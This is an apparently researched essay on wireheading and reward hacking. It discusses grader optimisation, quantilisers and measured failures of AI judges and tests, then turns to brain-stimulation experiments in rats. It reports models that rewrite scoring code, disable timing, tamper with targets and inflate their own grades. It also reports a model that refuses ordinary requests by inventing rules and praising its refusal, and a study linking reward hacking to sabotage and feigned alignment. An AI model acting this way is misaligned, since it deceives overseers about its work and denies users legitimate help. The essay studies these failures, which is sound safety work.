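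A commenter questioned both extensions. They asked why designers would train D to improve the ratings of future decisions instead of making the present one well. They also asked why a prediction module would seek resources, when its job is to solve the current prediction problem and any plan to acquire them would go to V for approval. The commenter thought that putting an improved module into a system tuned for the old one was an ordinary engineering problem, and probably wouldn't call it wireheading.

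These are good objections to the claim that D would scheme to rewire V, since scheming would require goals that extend beyond the current choice. They don't rule out a simpler failure, in which a D that cares only about the present decision takes the plan that V overrates most. A better D makes this failure more likely because it searches more plans.

Evaluators that exist only during training raise a related problem. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* treats weaknesses in "helper" systems, such as reward models, as the main concern because they can affect the alignment of the main system. An aligned main system with weaknesses of its own would not necessarily be dangerous, since it might be able to repair them. This is close to Nesov's view, but it depends on the helper having first done its job of aligning the main system. The same source rates training on human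 feedback as riskier than training a system to imitate people. Researchers have now measured many failures of trained evaluators.

### Turner's objection to maximising a grader's output

In two essays from 2022, Turner argued that designers should give up on agents that try to maximise an evaluator's output. In the design he criticises, an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* scores them, and the actor's only aim is a high score. Designers who want diamonds might build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce. But the actor would then aim for a high estimate, so it has an incentive to look for a plan that gets one without producing any diamonds.

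Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. She can make the child care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard. At first, both kinds of child act alike. Then the second kind, which consults a mental model of the mother, notices that the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that plans that involve standing near him score slightly higher. Once this child is far cleverer, it finds that it can make the model return 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9 by writing certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting its head to 63 degrees, without tampering with the mother or the model of her.

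Turner also thinks that simplifying the goal doesn't seem to help. A superintelligent actor could exploit a grader for petting dogs or playing noughts and crosses about as well as a grader for human values. He takes this as evidence that the design is the problem. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

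One possible fix is to improve the grader along with the actor, on the grounds that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. Turner replies that judging is no longer easier when the actor knows how the grader works and designs the plan to deceive it. Another possible fix is to limit the score to between 0 and 1. Good plans might then reach the maximum, but he expects many bad plans would too.

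A correspondent pointed out that some graders are perfectly safe, such as one that gives a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in a precise way, and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed, and narrowed his claim to say only that nobody knows how to design a maximising agent that picks a real-world plan that does what its designers wanted but that they could not have specified themselves. This narrower claim still covers nearly everything people would want a powerful planner for.

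Turner's alternative is the first child, who values hard work. In an imagined school day, this child predicts that a conversation about video games will leave him distracted in maths, so he leaves to discuss homework with another boy. He compares and rates his options as a means of working hard. Turner applies the same distinction to adults. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader. That person would be a grader optimiser only if the aim was to find the plan that *sounds* most fun. Someone who only uses a grader has no reason to search for a description that would trick their own sense of fun, and good reason to avoid one.

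The first child can still make serious mistakes. One reader suggested that the child might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner accepted this, but said that the child was not *searching* for plans that fool him. He also allowed that one of an agent's values might mislead another. For instance, an agent that wants a golden laptop might persuade itself that buying one would help the economy.

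Several readers were unconvinced. One argued that planning against a utility function is powerful and that nobody yet has a safe substitute. Unless planning turns out to be unnecessary, or everyone agrees not to build planners, somebody will have to find an evaluator that works with planners. Another thought that human brains choose plans in roughly the way Turner condemns. A third, Wei Dai, pointed out that people who search only a little still join cults and adopt destructive ideologies, some of which they invent themselves. An AI that does as much thinking as a whole society might encounter dangerous ideas at least as often.

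Turner replied that most such cases involve other people trying to persuade the victim, and that a reflective agent wants to avoid being fooled. But he became more worried about how common dangerous thoughts are. When asked how to make a child value hard work directly, he said he didn't know how to do it perfectly, but that it must be possible because people who care about hard work exist.

The essays make a strong case against an agent that searches widely and wants only a high score, but they give much less guidance on building the alternative. The first child also has to recognise hard work in a forecast, and he does this with a learned evaluator that has errors of its own. He avoids most of those errors because he doesn't search for plans that trigger them. How much safer this makes him depends on how many plans he considers and how common the deceptive ones are.

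### Searching less hard

If the danger grows with the search, designers could limit the search, most simply by restricting the list of actions. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* notes that chess programs consider only legal moves and play far better than any human without trying to hack the game. But no comparable set of rules separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones in a kitchen, and an evaluator can still misjudge the result of a permitted action.

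A *quantiliser* limits the search by starting from ordinary plans. The designers choose a base distribution of plans, such as those a human cleaner might produce, and a fraction $q$. The agent draws its plan at random from the top fraction $q$ of this distribution, ranked by score. With $q = 0.01$, it draws from the best 1%. The quantilising agent in Everitt and colleagues' grid world had no model of ordinary behaviour.

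The benefit follows from a short calculation. If a plan $a$ has probability $\gamma(a)$ in the base distribution, the quantiliser chooses it with probability at most

$$\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}.$$

With $q = 0.01$, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it would be in ordinary behaviour, however high its score. On average, the quantiliser's plans cause at most $1/q$ times as much harm as ordinary plans.

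Suppose one in a million human-like cleaning plans triggers a false score of one billion and has a true value of 0. The evaluator scores the rest correctly, and their scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Fraction of plans kept | Chance of choosing a false plan | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.68 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.77 |
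| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.89 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.86 |
| 1 in a million | Certain | 0 |

Greater selectivity helps at first, because the robot chooses better honest plans. Beyond a certain point, false plans make up so much of the remaining group that the average falls. The best setting in the table keeps one plan in 10,000, but the designers could find it only if they knew how common false plans are. If one plan in 10,000 were false instead of one in a million, the robot would choose only false plans at that setting.

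As in the grid world, the size of the false score makes no difference, so the robot no longer has a reason to prefer the long shot. But the risk accumulates over repeated choices. If the chance of choosing a false plan is 1 in 10,000 each time, a robot that makes 10,000 independent plans has a 63% chance of choosing at least one. A limit on the average may not be enough protection if a single false plan could cause a disaster.

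Turner objects that the designers still have to choose the base distribution. If it consists of every possible action sequence, nearly all are nonsense, and the few that score well may do so by fooling the grader. A base distribution of human-like plans avoids this, but requires a good model of what people would do. It also limits how far the agent can improve on human plans, since it will rarely produce one that no person would. In a comment thread on a newsletter from the research organisation Forethought, one participant called the idea "cool" but said that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

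A closely related method samples several plans from a generator that has learned what realistic plans look like, then takes the one with the highest score. The critic in the LessWrong thread compared this with searching for pictures of faces. Searching all possible arrangements of pixels for the highest score from a face detector may well produce a meaningless pattern that fools it. But if a generator trained on photographs produces 10,000 images, the critic would bet that the five highest-scoring images are all faces.

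Choosing the best of $N$ samples can make any plan at most $N$ times as likely as it was, because each draw has only the original chance of producing it. Choosing the best of 10,000 therefore has the same ceiling as a quantiliser that keeps one plan in 10,000. The respondent put this in terms of information, where picking one option from 10,000 uses about 13 bits of selection. If forcing a deceptive plan out of the generator would take $n$ bits, designers can safely use slightly fewer than $n$, though they may not know $n$.

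The protection lasts only while the generator remains independent of the evaluator. As the respondent pointed out, if designers also train the generator to produce high-scoring plans, it may start to produce the deceptive ones itself. The limit of $N$ would still hold, but relative to a generator that no longer produces ordinary plans.

### Coherent or incoherent behaviour

When a search breaks a learned evaluator, the agent might pursue a strange goal with great competence, or it might behave erratically. Millidge expects erratic behaviour. He first argues that a fixed utility function is hard to write, even for something as simple as maximising paperclips. If the function scores what the agent *sees*, the agent will spend its time staring at paperclips, since looking away lowers the score. If it scores the agent's internal model, it may stop making sense when the agent changes how it represents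 paperclips. So the agent will have to learn its utility function, probably with the same kind of network it uses for everything else.

According to Millidge, if a planner optimises hard enough to defeat the evaluator, its plan will fit the noise in the network and produce incoherent actions, so the agent could not coherently optimise beyond the point where its evaluator stops being accurate.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent that makes optimal decisions for any utility function, even a broken one, acts coherently. If the function comes to depend on the agent's sensor readings instead of the world behind them, the agent will steadily pursue those readings. AIXI with a suitable reward shows that such an agent is at least possible in theory. The commenter allowed that a sufficiently jagged function might make an agent act erratically, but saw no reason to expect this in general.

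The commenter is right about a fixed function and an agent that can maximise it. But practical agents replan as they go, so much depends on whether the error stays in the same place. If a robot's evaluator consistently overrates a certain type of carpet, the robot can spend weeks acquiring one. If the false score depends on tiny details of a description, each step the robot takes changes those details, and the highest-scoring plan may be different each time it replans. If a plan takes 100 steps and the maximum has a 5% chance of moving elsewhere at each step, the robot has only a 0.6% chance of finishing the plan it started. A robot that commits to its first plan and doesn't replan may still carry it out competently.

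Broad, stable errors are therefore more likely to produce a coherent strange goal, and narrow, unstable ones are more likely to produce confusion. Millidge's argument covers the second kind of error but gives no reason to think that a planner will meet only that kind. Confusion can also be harmful. Armstrong points out that an agent is merely useless if its prediction module breaks down and starts predicting that rocks and waterfalls will answer questions, but it may do a great deal of damage if its values become essentially random while its other modules still work.

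Millidge suggests that an agent should also learn how uncertain its evaluator is. A well-calibrated evaluator would report very high uncertainty on inputs far from its training data, and the agent would then be almost indifferent between its options. This would prevent many extreme scores from driving the agent's choice, including some that a range check would miss. But the uncertainty estimate is also learned, and Yudkowsky warns, in a passage Turner quotes, that a wide enough search will tend to find the flaws in that as well.

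## Evidence from reward models and language-model judges

Training a language model is a long search for outputs that an evaluator scores highly. Researchers can often measure how frequently high scores are wrong by comparing them with the results of a stricter check not used in training.

### Training against a separate evaluator

Many recent experiments use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each round has four steps.

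1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight.
2. A reward model, judge or test program scores each answer.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

The update for answer $i$ therefore depends on

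$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{sd}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its score and $\bar r$ is the group's average. Suppose every score is 0 or 1. If only one answer in eight gets a 1, its $A$ is 2.47. If six answers do, each has an $A$ of only 0.54. A false 1 therefore has the most influence on hard questions, where it may be the only 1 in the group.

Experiments of this kind can show that a false high score exists, that trial and error reaches it, and that the model's behaviour then shifts to produce it. They can't show that the finished model, which usually runs without the evaluator, represents the score or has it as a goal. An agent with a flawed evaluator built in would keep it after training and could search, at every decision, for actions that the evaluator scores too highly. But such an agent might also foresee a false reading and avoid it, which a training update can't do.

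### Near-empty answers that judges mark correct

The closest real case to a fail-high signal began with a training run that went wrong. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and checked whether the response matched the answer. During training, the responses shrank to a few words. On 5,000 further questions, the trained model gave the same stock opening phrase 94% of the time, with no solution after it, and the judge marked about 90% of its responses correct.

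Zhao and colleagues then tested ten existing judges with ten near-empty responses. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were short phrases that announce a solution without giving one, so a judge made an error whenever it accepted one. The questions came from five collections, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general reasoning.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst rate for one response on one collection |
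|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the problem. On real answers, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.88 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Real answers nearly always contain an attempt at a solution, so a test that uses only real answers leaves out the inputs that cause the problem.

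The false reading was also no higher than the reward for a correct answer, since the judge could only output yes or no. It captured the model because it was easy to produce and worked on nearly every question. Similarly, the corrupt tile captured Everitt and colleagues' grid-world agent with a reading only slightly above the accurate one.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest judges solve the question themselves and compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Consistent with this, removing the question from the large Qwen judge's instructions cut its error rate on primary-school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On one of the general reasoning collections, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need the question there anyway. Asking judges to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts reduced the large Qwen judge's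 average error rate to 50.9% but raised the seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge's to 40.4%.

Training new judges worked better. The researchers took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers, had another model write a step-by-step solution to each, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it an incorrect answer. They then trained the judges on all 180,000 examples, none of which contained the ten test responses. The seven-billion-parameter judge had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% and a highest rate of 2.9%, and it matched GPT-4o in agreement with human graders.

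The extra examples explain only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM starts from the same Qwen model and was trained on only the original 160,000 examples, which was apparently enough to lower the average to 1.1%. Adding the truncated solutions removed most of the remaining errors. A low rate on ten fixed responses also gives limited reassurance, because training will produce responses that are not on the list.

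### Which flaws training finds

A flaw in a judge affects training only if the model happens to produce an input that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call *exposure*,

$$N\times p\times \mathrm{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ is the starting model's chance of producing a given pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three false rewards per step.

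Lyu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model in 36 main runs, using seven judges. In 12 of the runs, the model learned to exploit a flaw in the judge. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread. The model exploited flaws only on hard questions, where a false reward matters most. One specialised judge, xVerify, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of questions, and the model never learned to exploit it.

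However, the original model produced such patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples that included them. Three control runs without those examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed without such fine-tuning, so the risk in ordinary training must vary a good deal with the model, judge and questions.

The first pattern to spread by fooling the judge may not be the one that lasts. Once it makes up most of each group of answers, its acceptance rate is roughly the average that other answers have to beat. A pattern that fools the judge more often can then replace it, if the model still occasionally produces that second pattern. This happened in three runs with only two planted patterns.

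John David Pressman, who has trained language-model agents, gave an informal account in 2025 of a similar progression. His evaluator was another language model that answered yes or no. At first the agent only occasionally repeated the word "yes". The repetition made the evaluator more likely to answer yes, and with further training the agent filled its output with the word, whatever the question. Pressman's remedy was to suppress the early repetition, so that training had no gradual path to the full strategy. He thought this would only delay the problem with a capable planner, which could work out the strategy without stumbling on it first.

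This is one developer's observation, and Pressman gave no rates, but it fits what Lyu and colleagues measured. A habit can start for unrelated reasons and grow if the judge rewards it often enough.

Judges can also fail low, by rejecting good answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when a judge systematically and wrongly rejects some kind of answer, the trained model learns to refuse to give it. The cleaning robot similarly avoided the bathroom when glare made the bathroom score 0.

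### High scores for worse answers

Most failures are more gradual than a collapse into empty answers. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues published a method that became the standard way to study them. A large model stands in for human preferences and supplies the data to train a smaller evaluator, whose scores are then used to train a third model. As training goes on, the third model's answers keep scoring higher with the small evaluator, while their scores from the large model rise at first and then fall.

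The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists three sources of the error: the reward model can't represent preferences perfectly, it overfits its training examples, and the language model is optimized too strongly against it. The lecture describes the penalty for drifting from the starting model as the main control in practice.

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) repeated the design with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. Every model trained against a judge that didn't reason ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent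 it, and neither did a drift penalty.

Liu and colleagues found that one model trained against a judge that reasoned first had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add an assessment praising its own refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. Judges that reasoned first had seemed to solve the problem, because the models trained against them also scored highly with the gold-standard judge. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to warn against the trick didn't help. The same model beat a Gemini model about 90% of the time in a public creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

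In this experiment the gold-standard score was wrong, and the usual graph would have shown steady improvement. A strong judge is therefore a doubtful substitute for the truth once a model has trained against a close imitation of that judge.

Similar problems can arise when the judge shares the model's weaknesses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen model answer school arithmetic problems and judge its answers without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers had become tidier and more plausible. When Zhou used the same training method to reward correct answers instead, the judge's scores did not inflate.

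Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without showing its reasoning. If a fraction $a$ of the answers is correct, the acceptance rate can exceed the accuracy by at most $1-a$, so even a judge that accepts every wrong answer has little effect when nearly all the answers are right. With $a=0.2$ the limit is 80 percentage points, and the observed gap was 74. In a test where the model could reason and started with 84% accuracy, the gap was only about 9 points.

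The best remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the response. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, because it accepted a wrong answer only if it had independently made the same mistake. Merely instructing it to recompute the answer left the rate at 71.9%. This result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' suspicion that large judges fail because they solve the question themselves. Zhou's judge had to compare its solution with the response, whereas Zhao's judges may have compared theirs with the correct answer and ignored the response.

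Zhou found the same inflation without any training, by generating several answers and keeping the ones the judge rated highest. This is relevant to agents with a built-in evaluator because a simple planner also picks the highest-rated option.

Developers can also combine a judge with a check that is harder to manipulate. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how software environments will respond to an agent, and warns that such a model can learn to raise the judge's score by inserting praise for itself into its predictions. Its developers base part of the reward on a fixed rule that checks whether the prediction is correct, regardless of any praise it contains.

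### A model that sets its own reward

Zhou's model influenced its judge through the content of its answers, whereas Africa and Ting let a model write its own reward directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions.

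| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

They predicted the result with a short proof. If one action always earns the maximum reward of 1, and honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$ on average, the first action is better by at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$ in every situation. The proof assumes that the false reading is always available, so the experiment mainly tested whether training would find it.

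In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95, while its external score was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control. Grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average external score, was about 0.92. In the Honest condition, grade inflation was about 0.55 for summaries and close to zero or negative for the other two tasks.

Separating the grade from the reward therefore removed about 0.37 of the inflation on summaries. Africa and Ting attribute the remaining 0.55 to ordinary overconfidence. Some of that 0.55 may come from the external score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary can use different words, so a fair self-grade might still look inflated.

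Wireheading didn't always stop a model from doing the task. Mistral gave itself inflated grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right. Because the reward was already near its maximum, training put little pressure on the answers to get better or worse.

The result shows that training can teach a language model to use direct control of the reward within a few hundred rounds. The experimenters gave the models that control, so the result isn't evidence of whether a model would seek it out.

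### Test programs that report success

Tests written in code avoid the vagueness of a judge, but a model that can edit files may be able to change the tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for measuring this tampering exactly. The model must combine numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that checks the solution. A hidden check on the original problem shows whether a passing result is genuine.

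Two of the eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then gave the others preliminary training on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. They had kept only solutions that passed the tests, a filter that cannot remove successful cheats. After reinforcement learning, one seven-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated on 96% of problems. A Llama model of similar size still hardly ever cheated, so the examples were not enough on their own to produce cheating in every model.

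The models also cheated in different ways. The Qwen model with the 96% rate rewrote the checking function to report success. A smaller Qwen model that had learned without examples instead changed the target to a number it could reach. Both count as tampering because each model altered something that determined the test's result.

Larger models do this outside training as well. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes several such attempts by OpenAI's o3. When asked to write a fast program, o3 found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, then disabled part of the timing so that its program seemed to take almost no time. In another task, it replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

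METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one collection of tasks. On a second collection, the rate was roughly 30%, more than 43 times as high, and on one task it occurred in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher because the model could read the whole scoring function in the second collection. METR found many of these cases by looking for suspiciously high scores, but this didn't work on the first collection because scores there were capped at 1. Capping a sensor's output hides faults in the same way, by turning a fault current into a full-scale reading.

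After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it said no every time. In one task, telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect. METR notes that o3 received no reward for these scores, and thinks the model learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over. This is relevant to Turner's argument that training by reward need not produce a desire for reward. Either a habit of beating tests or a general wish for high scores would explain the behaviour, and these results don't distinguish between these explanations.

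*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as searching logs and building data-processing systems. Exploitation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These rates include tampering and milder shortcuts, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader. Simple changes to the environment, including restricting access to such files, cut exploitation by 87.7% without reducing the success rate.

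Reinforcement learning appears to be part of the cause. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1-Zero but had little reinforcement learning, exploited Thaman's tasks only 0.6% of the time, though the two models' training also differed in other ways. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning and found that specification gaming increased by 32% to 170%. The increase was much larger in coding tasks than in other tasks.

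Their tasks include ordinary exploitation without tampering. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one article is missing. The scoring program checks only that every summary exists and has the right format, and some models invent the missing one. In another, a customer-service model has to send every customer a link to rate its performance. Exploitation here means withholding the link more often from rude customers, which skews which customers rate the model.

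EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Reinforcement learning on these problems produced less cheating than the researchers had expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models don't readily generalize cheating from one problem to another. OpenAI's open models generalized it much more easily in supervised training.

If a habit of reward hacking does spread, it may lead to misbehaviour other than cheating. Thaman summarises a November 2025 study of Anthropic's production training environments, in which a model that learned to exploit coding tasks also showed broader misalignment in some tests, including sabotage and pretending to share its developers' aims. Some countermeasures reduced these effects. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested another countermeasure, training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that present reward hacking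 as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers then trained the model on coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and the documents did not prevent the broader misalignment.

*EvilGenie* (2025) reports explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code on its benchmark, and finds that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases. But if the judge is used to punish cheating in training, it becomes another evaluator for the model to exploit. METR warns that models may learn to cheat in ways the judge misses, and suggests using detected cases to repair the scoring program instead.

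### Three kinds of failure

The table sorts the main cases by how the high score arose. An *extreme false reading* occurs when an intact evaluator gives a top score to something with almost none of the quality the evaluator was meant to detect.

| Case | How the score became high | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Near-empty answers | An intact judge accepted responses with no solution | Extreme false reading |
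| Repeated "yes" | The repetition swayed an intact judge | Extreme false reading |
| Refusals with invented rules | The model's text misled the judge about what the task allowed | Extreme false reading, close to tampering |
| Plausible wrong arithmetic | The judge rewarded plausibility | Exploitation of a poor measure |
| Invented article summary | The program checked only presence and format | Exploitation of a poor measure |
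| Inflated self-grades | The model wrote its own reward | Tampering, through access the experimenters provided |
| Rating link withheld from rude customers | The model influenced who judged it | Mild tampering |
| Rewritten tests or targets | The model changed what determined the verdict | Tampering |

The refusals are the hardest to classify. They were adversarial inputs if the judge merely overrated them, but if it took the invented rules as part of its own instructions, the model had in effect rewritten those instructions without ever having access to them.

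All of the judges' false readings in the table were within the normal range, so a check like NE 43 would not have caught any of them. The closest case to an out-of-range signal was o3's almost instantaneous program, whose implausibly good score helped METR find the cheating.

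## Brain stimulation, drugs and exaggerated stimuli in animals

A brain has no single part like a reward model, whose every score researchers can log. Several circuits affect what an animal seeks, and hunger, hormones and surroundings change how strong each circuit's effect is. Yet a small current from a quarter-millimetre wire in the right part of the brain can dominate a rat's behaviour for hours.

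### Rats that pressed for current

James Olds discovered the rewarding effect of electrical brain stimulation partly by accident. Norgren (2015) recalls in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds was new to brain surgery and placed the electrode well forward of its target in the rat's midbrain. Olds switched on the current whenever the rat visited a certain corner, and the rat kept going back there. It died before the tests were finished and its brain could not be recovered, so nobody knows exactly where the electrode was.

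In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner moved the test to a box with a lever that sent current through the electrode. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* gives the results for 15 rats. Each day the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes. The table shows the percentage of 30-second intervals in which the rats pressed the lever.

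| Electrode site | Rats | Current on | Current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

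Rats with electrodes in the septal area, in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus, clearly pressed the lever for the current. Current in the hippocampus, corpus callosum and caudate nucleus made almost no difference to pressing. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate pressed only when the current was off, which suggests that they disliked it. Most sites were tested in only one or two rats, so the results show only roughly how the effect varies across the brain.

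*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports a larger survey of 76 electrode sites. Rats sought the current at 36 sites and avoided it at 11, and it had no effect on motivation at the other 29. Rats that got nothing for pressing soon slowed to about five presses an hour or fewer. The rate was about 200 an hour with an electrode in the anterior forebrain, often about 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus, and as high as 7,000 in one part of the tegmentum. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, so a rat had to keep pressing to get more.

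Raising the current did not always increase the rate of pressing. At one septal site, 10 microamps produced the full rate, and 150 microamps did not increase it. In the middle hypothalamus, the rate dipped as the current rose, apparently because the stronger current spread to cells whose stimulation was punishing. Olds assumed that each cell either fires or doesn't, so a stronger current can only make more cells fire. These experiments had no equivalent of the cleaning robot's reading of one billion.

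Hunger increased pressing at some sites, and male hormones increased it at others. One castrated rat had an electrode in the caudate nucleus, a site that had looked neutral in 1954. It pressed for 15 microamps when its hormone level was high but did not press even for 55 when the level was low.

Olds also tested whether the rats were seeking the current or just pressing compulsively in a small box. He had hungry rats run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on day one and 12 seconds on day four. They had received no current yet that day, so they had learned where the pedal was and were hurrying to it.

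The rats were much less persistent without current. In a 1956 article that HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces, Olds describes switching off the current after half an hour. The rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep, but a single free shock started it pressing again. The simple learner in the earlier spike example needed 110 disappointing tries before it gave up, so a rat evidently doesn't choose by slowly averaging its past rewards.

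### Whether the rats starved

Olds put a rat that had not eaten for 24 hours on a T-shaped platform, with food at the end of both arms and electrical brain stimulation halfway along the right one. The rat always stopped for the stimulation and never reached the food. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next lever. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for brain stimulation than hungry rats did for food. These results are less extreme than the familiar story that rats with electrodes ignore food and press a lever until they die.

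Olds also let rats press the lever around the clock. One with a hypothalamic electrode pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, then slept and started again. Rats with forebrain electrodes did not sustain such rates. One that had pressed 1,000 times in its single daily hour pressed only 1,000 times in 24 hours when the lever was available all day.

The claim that rats will starve themselves for brain stimulation goes back to experiments on food-deprived rats, such as Routtenberg and Lindy's (1965) *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*. Food and stimulation were available together, but only for a limited time each day. This was the rats' only chance to eat, and some spent it on stimulation instead, to the point of starvation. This is strong evidence that rats can choose stimulation over food even when they badly need to eat. It doesn't show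 that a rat with constant access to food would starve, since it could eat during breaks from stimulation.

### Wanting without liking

Olds interpreted the pressing as a sign of pleasure. Later researchers came to see it as a sign of *wanting* (being drawn to a reward), which is distinct from *liking* (the pleasure of having it), according to *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction*.

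Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe experiments that separated wanting a reward from liking it. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do, so researchers can measure liking without relying on how hard the rats work for a reward. Researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in two reward-related regions of some rats' brains. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet they reacted normally to sugar solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food without making them like it more.

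*Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) found that every rat that ate when stimulated in this region also pressed at high rates to get the same stimulation. If the current makes a rat hungry, it is odd that the rat seeks it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests that the current instead produces wanting, which can attach to food or to the stimulation itself.

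The human stimulation cases are few and hard to interpret. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported on a patient known as B-19, who described pleasure, alertness and warmth, and protested whenever Heath's team took the stimulator away. Ethicists have since condemned experiments of this kind. In a case published in 1986, a woman who could stimulate her own brain at home spent whole days doing it, neglected her family and hygiene, and wore an open sore into the finger she used to adjust the current. Two cases are too few to show how often people with such stimulators would behave this way.

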